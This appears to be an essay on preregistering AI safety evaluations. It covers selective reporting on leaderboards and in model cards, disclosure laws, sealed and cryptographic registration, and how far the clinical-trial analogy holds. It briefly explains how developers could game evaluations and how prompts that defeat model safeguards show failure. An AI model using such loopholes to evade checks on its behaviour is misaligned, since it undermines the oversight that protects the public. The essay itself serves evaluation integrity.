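Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every version's score, with no option to withdraw it, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena adopted neither proposal. Its April 2026 policy still lets companies test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing.

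The policy is stricter about models that are already public. Once Arena starts testing one, the company cannot stop the test, and Arena will release the score whatever it is. A journal makes the same kind of commitment when it accepts a Registered Report. If the votes behind a score came from private testing, Arena labels the score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on the released model.

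Fresh votes correct well for luck, because the company didn't use them to choose the version. But their effect depends on whether Arena discards the earlier votes. If it combined 1,000 private votes that exaggerated a score by 22 points with 2,000 fresh ones, the score would still be about 7 points too high, though this error would shrink as more people voted.

Readers can't tell from fresh votes how many versions a company tried. Arena says it has always published results only for models that the public can use, which is a sensible rule for a ranking meant to help people choose a model. It could still publish the number of private versions beside each company's score without revealing what they were.

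### What companies put in their model reports

Arena at least has its own record of the private tests. When a company tests a model on its own computers, nobody outside may know that the test took place. The public's information about these tests usually comes from the model report (also called a model card or system card) that the company publishes when it releases a model.

Some of the most important tests in these reports ask whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting them, drawn up with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, AI companies and non-profit groups. It has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all. Several of them make selective reporting harder:

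- The company gives the number of questions it used and, if it used only part of a longer test, explains how it chose them.
- It identifies the version of the model it tested and says whether that version is the one it released.
- It states how many times it ran the test and how uncertain the result is.
- It reports results under other important conditions, such as with different safeguards or tools, or says that it did not try any.
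- It says which scores would indicate a dangerous ability, and whether it set those thresholds before or after the test.

McCaslin and colleagues include a sample answer in which a company registers its threshold with an outside organisation in advance. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A company that chose the threshold after seeing the results could set it just above the model's score.

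None of the 28 criteria requires a company to list every test it ran. They apply to the tests in the report, so a company could describe five tests perfectly and leave out a sixth.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the standard. On each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind 5 of 19. There were seven criteria that no company satisfied. For example, none gave a sample question or said what combination of results would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk.

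These omissions can change how a reader understands a result. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a multiple-choice virology test with one correct answer per question. The test's developers later ran the harder version they recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would therefore have missed an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. OpenAI probably didn't choose the easier version to hide this, since the developers had not yet published their recommendation.

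Reed and colleagues all helped write the standard they applied, and their judgements were partly subjective, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. They also chose some of the most detailed reports of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists more than ten biological and chemical tests for Claude Opus 4 and none for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. When a result is missing, the company may never have run the test or may have chosen not to publish the result, and readers usually cannot tell which.

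A newer study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), covers many more models in less depth. It collected about 102,000 published test results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the entries lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Some of the missing settings may be available in sources the study didn't cover.

For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organisation had reported a result, so readers had no second result to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Different settings could explain many of these differences without anyone having hidden a bad score, but readers can't check that if the settings aren't reported.

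Some researchers hope that outside checks will limit selective disclosure. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that companies have reasons to present their models favourably, and suggests third-party audits and tests by other researchers. Those tests can correct a misleading score once a model is public, but they can't recover the results of earlier versions that only the company had.

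### What the law requires companies to disclose

Legislators have begun to require some disclosure. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to keep technical documentation that includes how they tested the model and the results, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Some open models are exempt from this requirement. For models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, companies must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

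The Act doesn't require a company to declare a test before running it, or to publish every result. Regulators could still compare the documentation with what the company told the public, much as Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on antidepressants with journal articles. But the AI Office has no earlier declaration to check the documentation against, so it could miss a test that the company left out.

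California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that they must publish reports summarising the results of their risk assessments and any third-party evaluations, and submit regular summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk.

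These duties require summaries, which can leave out individual tests. The law also doesn't require companies to register tests in advance. Its protections for whistleblowers may matter more for unreported results, because employees are often the only people who know about such tests and might reveal them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed stronger rules for the whole United States in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Companies would have to assess risks each time they began training a leading model or using one internally, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models for biological, cybersecurity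 and other dangers, and the government could block a release.

| Rule | Must companies declare a test before running it? | Must they report every result? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | No explicit duty; evaluation results go into documentation for regulators |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | No | No; they publish and submit summaries |
| Amodei's proposal | No, but they would assess risks when training begins | Not specified; evaluators inside the company could see unpublished results |

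The proposal would improve on existing law in two ways. An assessment at the start of training would create a dated record that a model existed, even if the company never released it. Outside testers would know how many tests they had run, so the company could not quietly drop the worst results from the testers' records. Stanton reports that evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices, which might let them notice tests missing from its public report. Whether they could tell anyone would depend on the terms of their access.

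Amodei's company, Anthropic, would be subject to these rules and has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Congress may not act soon. The Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

### Tests that lose their value once published

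A law that copied trial registration exactly would risk inflating AI models' test scores. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, and if that text includes a published test's questions and answers, a later model may memorize them and score higher even if its abilities haven't improved. Medicine doesn't have this problem, because publishing the plan for a blood-pressure trial doesn't change anyone's blood pressure.

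Training on material that resembles a test can also raise the score. Singh and colleagues trained a model with and without data from Arena and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar questions. The model won 49.9% of its comparisons when Arena data made up 70% of the training examples, up from 23.5% with none. It improved little on other tasks. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and doesn't measure performance on the live ranking, but the experiment still shows that such a gain can be narrow.

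Companies also have a security reason to keep some questions private, since a detailed test of weapon-making knowledge could help someone make a weapon. The STREAM standard therefore calls for only one sample question, with dangerous details removed. If a later model had memorised one of the 33 questions in Anthropic's private test of bioweapons knowledge, its score would rise by at most about 3 percentage points. A company can show other sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then confirms publicly that it has seen them.

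### Sealed plans and digital fingerprints

A company can commit to a test plan in advance without publishing the questions. In sealed registration, for example, the company sends its plan to an outside registry, which records the date and keeps the contents private until an agreed time. Psychologists can already do this for ordinary studies. If publishing the plan would be dangerous, the registry could show it only to an auditor.

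The other way is a cryptographic commitment, which doesn't require the company to show its plan to anyone at first. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the file's digital fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, while changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work backwards from the fingerprint to the file, or find a second file that matches it. The company would proceed as follows:

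1. It writes the plan, including the questions, the version of the model, the number of runs and the score that would count as dangerous.
2. It adds a long random number to the file and calculates the fingerprint.
3. It publishes the fingerprint somewhere that records the date and that the company can't alter.
4. It runs the test.
5. It releases the plan and the random number, and anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check that it matches.

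Without the random number, if the only secret in the plan were a whole-number threshold from 0% to 100%, an outsider could calculate all 101 possible fingerprints and see which one matched. A company can also make a separate fingerprint for each test question, using a different random number each time. It can then later reveal one question and prove that it was in the original test while keeping the others secret.

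Both methods can show that a plan existed by a certain date and hasn't been changed since. They can't show that the company hadn't already run the test, a limitation of date stamps for any inexpensive experiment. A plan filed before training begins would be much more convincing, although the company would still know how earlier models had done. A natural time to file one would be during the risk assessment that Amodei proposes for the start of training.

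A matching fingerprint also cannot show that the company followed its plan, tested the model it named or reported the score truthfully. To check those things, someone independent would have to watch the test, examine its records or run it again.

A company can also commit to several plans and reveal only the convenient one. It might publish three fingerprints, for plans that set the danger threshold at 50%, 60% and 70%. If the model scored 65%, the company could reveal only the third plan and announce that the model had passed a test fixed in advance. A registry can prevent this by numbering each company's entries, publishing the count and requiring the company to reveal every plan by a deadline, at least to an auditor. These rules would not expose tests that the company never registered.

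## Where the comparison with clinical trials holds and where it fails

Outside clinical trials, hardly anyone has to register an experiment on an AI system before running it. Some researchers want to require it, and they often cite medicine as the example to follow.

### The argument for a mandate

In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol for planning AI evaluations and registering the plans. They compare AI developers with drug companies, which have often hidden evidence that a drug did not work or had side effects. An AI developer has a similar incentive to make its product look good, and can choose the benchmarks, rival models and scoring methods that favor it.

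Academics have a similar incentive, because positive results are easier to publish. Bell and Kampman point out that machine learning researchers, like psychologists, study complicated systems that behave in surprising ways, and can search through a model's settings until something works. Some psychology journals reject papers that fail their reproducibility standards, but in 2021 Bell and Kampman described machine learning's checklists as "never binding". NeurIPS now rejects papers without a checklist, though authors can still answer "no" to most of the questions.

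Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, support a preregistration mandate. Their main concern is that if many published findings are unreliable, government officials can't tell which risks are real, and companies that know more than the regulators can steer the rules to suit themselves. They expect the problem to get harder to fix as the number of papers grows. Between 2019 and 2024, the number of papers published each year rose by 72% in computing (all of computing, not only AI) and by 26% in biomedicine.

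Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams give the example of *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 economics paper which reported that growth falls sharply in heavily indebted countries. Governments used it to support spending cuts, and other researchers later found missing data and calculation errors. The case shows that a faulty paper can influence policy, but it supports open data and code more than preregistration, which would not have caught a calculation error. The paper's influence is also easy to overstate. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams link it to a 2012 European treaty that limits government debt to 60% of GDP, but the EU had adopted that limit in 1992.

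The best argument for making registration compulsory is that voluntary registration has seldom worked. Few researchers used ClinicalTrials.gov until journal editors began refusing unregistered trials, and AI researchers have been no more willing to register their work. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) recommends preregistration as a gold standard, according to Carro and colleagues, but *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes the practice as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". A funding application on Manifund reports that Reuel and colleagues looked for preregistration details for 635 benchmarks and found none. The applicant is seeking money to build a registration tool, and so has a reason to emphasize the lack of preregistration.

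Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also mention a narrower mandate covering at least the research used for policy. This mandate is easier to defend because wrong results in such research can affect people who had no part in it.

### What the comparison assumes

Registration suits clinical trials because of several features that other research may lack. Anyone who argues from trials to AI is assuming that:

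- each study is a unit that outsiders can count, with a clear start;
- somebody controls something researchers need, and can refuse those who break the rule;
- researchers can fix their outcomes in advance;
- hidden results harm people who rely on the published record;
- researchers can share their materials without causing serious harm;
- somebody can afford to check the work.

These assumptions fit some kinds of AI research better than others. The table compares papers on new methods (such as a better way to train an image classifier), science that uses machine learning as a tool (such as predicting disease from genes), experiments on how AI models behave, and companies' safety tests of their own models.

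| Assumption | New methods | Machine learning as a tool | Experiments on models | Company safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable, with a clear start | Weak | Good for new data, weak for old | Countable, but the start is easy to hide | Good for final tests only |
| Someone can refuse | Conferences, but not for preprints | Journals; also ethics committees and regulators if patients take part | Conferences and journals, but not for preprints | Weak |
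| Outcomes fixed in advance | The comparison, but not the method | Good | Good | Possible, but experts dispute what to measure |
| Hidden results do harm | Mostly wasted effort | Can be as serious as in medicine | Depends on who uses the results | Serious |
| Safe to share | Usually | Depends on the data | Usually | Often unsafe in public |
| Affordable to check | Yes, unless training is expensive | Usually | Yes | Yes, but outsiders need access |

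### When a study begins

A clinical trial begins when the first patient enrols, and the patient, the clinic and the ethics committee all know about it. A machine learning project on a new method has no such clear start, because a team may train dozens of small models before anyone knows whether there will be a paper. If every run had to be registered, the registry would fill up with debugging runs. Requiring registration only for the last experiment would let researchers wait until they knew how it would turn out.

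Scientists who use machine learning on newly collected data can register their studies before they collect it. Those who use an existing dataset may already have looked at it, but medicine has the same difficulty with research on old records, which the journal editors' rule doesn't cover.

Experiments on AI models are easy to count but also easy to run in secret before registering. As a partial solution, Carro and colleagues suggest having a reviewer or auditor ask for changes to the plan. A team that had already run the experiment would then have to run it again in a different form. When experiments are expensive, even small changes might deter people from running them before registering. But when a run costs a dollar, the reviewer would need to change something that could affect the result, for example by supplying new questions.

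Companies test their models throughout development, so a count of every test would mean little. Carro and colleagues recommend specifying at the start which tests will track progress and which will judge the finished model. Outsiders could then count the final tests and easily notice a missing result.

The company must also test the same model it sells. A drug has a fixed chemical formula, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model can keep its name while the company changes its weights, its safety filters or the system that runs it. A registry entry with only the public name could therefore describe a model that no longer exists. The company could register a digital fingerprint of the weights and filters, though users who reach the model over the internet couldn't check that the model they were using matched it.

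### What researchers can fix in advance

Researchers developing a method can't sensibly commit to its details in advance, because the project's purpose is to work them out. Jessica calls it "needlessly restrictive" to choose the type of model beforehand when the aim is prediction. Bell and Kampman likewise accept that tuning a model is often exploratory, and they note that psychologists disagree about preregistering computational work. They suggest registering the range of settings to search, or the procedure for searching it. Researchers can also commit to the final comparison, including the datasets, the rival methods and how much tuning each will get.

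Experiments on existing models are much closer to trials in this respect. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of arithmetic errors in language models, used six plans, at least one for each model. The researchers locked each plan, including its predictions and their numerical pass marks, before they had any held-out results for that model. They used what they learned from earlier models to set sensible pass marks for later ones, which shows that a registered project can still adapt.

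Registering a plan also lets readers see departures from it. *Visible but Not Avoided* (2026) registered its main outcome, exclusions, stopping rule and the result that would count against its hypothesis. It reports that one run ended after 179 of about 2,484 planned requests because an account shared with other projects had reached its spending limit. Without the plan, a reader could have taken 179 for the intended sample.

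Safety tests need a scoring method fixed in advance as much as any experiment does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* examined how a model's measured safety changes when other software directs it through a task. It found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. A company that chose the method after seeing the results could therefore pick one that supported the conclusion it wanted.

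A company can commit to a test and still measure the wrong thing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats clinical research and aviation as useful models for AI, but warns that experts disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about the endpoint of a trial. Doctors agree that deaths matter, but there is no similar agreement on what score on a virology quiz would mean that a model could help a beginner make a weapon. Registration would at least show which score the company had chosen.

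### Who could refuse

Medical researchers need other people's permission at several points. An ethics committee must approve a trial before it starts, journal editors decide whether to publish the results, and a regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug.

For academic AI papers, conference organisers have the power most comparable to that of medical journal editors. Academics need papers at NeurIPS or ICML much as medical researchers need papers in leading journals. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams accept that a mandate would need the agreement of publishing venues and reviewers. A single conference would struggle to impose a strict rule because authors could submit elsewhere, so the organisers would probably have to act together, as the medical editors did.

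Even if machine learning conferences rejected unregistered papers, researchers could still post them online as preprints, which other people read, cite and build on, so the conferences couldn't keep unregistered results out of circulation. Medical editors have a milder version of this problem, as most of the late-registered trials that *The BMJ* rejected appeared in other journals.

Ethics committees are seldom involved in experiments on AI models, because these experiments usually have no human participants. The company that hosts a model could in principle use its logs to show how often a team had run an experiment before registering it. But enforcing registration dates this way would have a serious drawback, because it would give companies power over the researchers who study them.

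Science that uses machine learning as a tool needs no new authority. A cancer researcher who uses a model still has to satisfy a medical journal, and also an ethics committee if the work involves patients. Those bodies could extend their existing rules to cover machine learning.

Companies' safety tests have the weakest gatekeepers. The company builds the model, chooses the tests and publishes the report itself, so no editor can refuse it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reports that regulators have begun to treat these tests as their main evidence. Regulators could therefore refuse any test that the company had not registered. Carro and colleagues suggest that government AI institutes or the EU's AI Office, where two of them work, could adopt their protocol. They also suggest writing it into evaluation contracts, so a large customer such as a health service could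 insist on it before buying.

A general-purpose model does not need approval from any of these bodies before its release, whereas a new drug needs approval from the FDA. Amodei's proposal to let the US government block releases would come much closer to FDA approval.

### Who gets hurt

Hidden failures matter less for most new machine learning methods than for drugs. If a team conceals that its training trick usually fails, other teams waste time and computing power on it, but they find out fairly quickly when it doesn't work for them. A doctor who prescribes an ineffective antidepressant may never find out, because some patients recover anyway.

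The harm can be as serious as in medicine when scientists use machine learning to choose treatments or drug candidates. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a project that tried to repeat 193 laboratory experiments in cancer biology. It completed 50, and the effects were on average 85% smaller than in the original papers. Laboratory results like these help decide which drugs doctors test on patients, some of whom could have received another treatment. A model that overstated a drug's promise could cause the same harm.

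In machine learning, companies' safety tests most closely resemble drug trials, because the company sells the product it tests. Many of the people at risk will never read the report or even use the model. Experiments by outside researchers matter in the same way if regulators or companies act on them, but they matter much less if only other researchers read them.

### Dangerous models and test questions

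A rule requiring companies to publish everything could itself cause harm. Once a developer has released a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Publishing test questions about weapons could also help people who intend harm.

The risk of misuse is a good reason not to require public release of the most capable models or the most sensitive tests. But it does little to justify exempting companies from registration, because a sealed entry reveals little more than that a test exists. It also doesn't apply to most academic work, since models such as image classifiers are hard to use for serious harm. And a company shouldn't be the only judge of what is too dangerous to share, because it may also have commercial reasons for secrecy, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3.

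Medicine's controlled-access repositories are a better precedent than full publication. An AI company could likewise let approved researchers query a restricted model or read a restricted test on a secure computer. Carro and colleagues allow for this by letting evaluators keep a plan private or share it only with secure third parties or a review board. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written for an international network of government AI institutes, asks evaluators to share enough information for people to understand and trust a result. For a hazardous test, only the approved outsiders may be able to receive that much information.

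An outside auditor can go further by searching the company's records for tests it left out of its report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) discusses third-party assessment of leading AI companies' safety and security practices. According to the Manifund application, it also recommends registering evaluation plans before anyone knows the results. Governments have already done some outside testing. McCaslin and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation of OpenAI's o1 before its release, and Carro and colleagues report that the institute preregisters evaluations partly to work faster.

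Auditors and controlled access can replace public release for checking a result, but not for researchers who want to build on the work. Much also depends on whether the auditors can publish what they find. The FDA's confidential access to the antidepressant trials helped it judge the drugs, but didn't improve the public record until outsiders obtained its reviews. An auditor of AI companies would need the right to publish at least the number of tests and any tests that the company's report omitted. It would also need some protection from retaliation by the company, particularly if the company chose and paid it.

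### The burden on smaller groups

A mandate could also favour researchers with money, because a company can hire someone to handle the preregistration forms that a PhD student has to complete alone. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration made projects longer and more stressful, although they still recommended it.

Writing a plan is fairly cheap, but rules about sample size would cost more. Suppose a new method improves a score by one point, and repeated training runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% level, a team would need about 17 runs of the new method and 17 of the old one. These would cost $3,400 at $100 a run, which many university groups could find, but $3.4 million at $100,000 a run, which only a large company could afford.

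Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams propose giving researchers free computing time at public centres such as the EU's planned "AI factories". That would help, but public centres are unlikely to pay for 34 runs of every large model. A fairer rule would require researchers to report how many runs they did and how much the results varied, and to limit their claims accordingly. A small group could then publish a single expensive run as long as it admitted the result might be luck.

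Some forms of registration would save small groups money. Bell and Kampman note that reviewers of a Registered Report can comment on the design before the researchers spend anything on computing. Without that review, a student could lose a whole year's budget to a flaw that would set a large company back only a week. Experiments on existing models are cheaper still. One of the experiments in *Visible but Not Avoided* had a spending limit of $1, later raised to $1.75, so checking it would cost very little.

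The more serious unfairness is that a mandate enforced by conferences would bind academics, who need conference papers, but not a company that publishes its results on its own website. The people with the least money would face the strictest rules, and some of the tests that matter most to the public would be exempt. This is a strong argument against a mandate that covers only conferences. It is also a reason to begin with companies' safety tests, since a company that can afford to train a leading model can afford to register the tests it runs on it.

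### Proofs that anyone can check

Outsiders can sometimes verify a result without seeing how the researchers got it. In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture in computer science, and others could check the result without the model.

The conjecture concerns a puzzle known as 3-SAT. There are *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The question is whether any combination of values meets every condition. Trying them all takes up to 2^*n* steps. According to the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed number *c* greater than zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI's algorithm replaces *cn* with an exponent that grows roughly like

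*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

The fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI published the argument as an ordinary paper and also in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program confirms that each step follows logically from earlier ones, so readers don't have to trust the company or its model. They still have to check that the formal statement means what the company says. Szeider did this within a day in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but it is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs.

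A checked proof guarantees only that the theorem is true. Szeider calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and conditions, a number with more than 39,000 digits, so it will never speed up a real computation. OpenAI did not state this limit in its paper. It described its new manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to study them.

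The proof also has to be public. In September, OpenAI announced on a press call that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. It said that Lean had certified the proof, which according to Scientific American "all but guarantees its correctness". But The Next Web reported at the time that OpenAI had not published the proof. Two mathematicians working on related problems, by contrast, had posted Lean files that anyone could run.

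Even in mathematics, some results are hard to put into this form. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a computer can combine a few strings of bits quickly. Human readers accept this at a glance, but proving it in Lean takes a lot of work.

An experiment can't come with a certificate of this kind, because its conclusion goes beyond what the researchers observed. Suppose a company makes 1,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model, and all of them fail. Software could confirm that the company counted correctly. But even if the attempts were a random sample of what users will try, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million attempts. And what determined attackers try won't resemble a random sample. Software also can't establish that the test was sensible. Olteanu,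 Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Rigor in AI*, point out that researchers can apply their methods correctly without showing that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

Failed attempts also matter for safety tests, unlike for proofs. A correct proof is still valid if OpenAI's model produced a thousand wrong ones first, but the best result from a thousand versions of a safety test would mean very little.

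Safety testing comes closest to proof when it shows that a model *can* fail. If a researcher finds a prompt that defeats the safeguards, someone else can check the result by trying the prompt on the same model. To show that its model is safe, a company has to establish that no such prompt exists, or that users will almost never find one, and a single example can't establish either.
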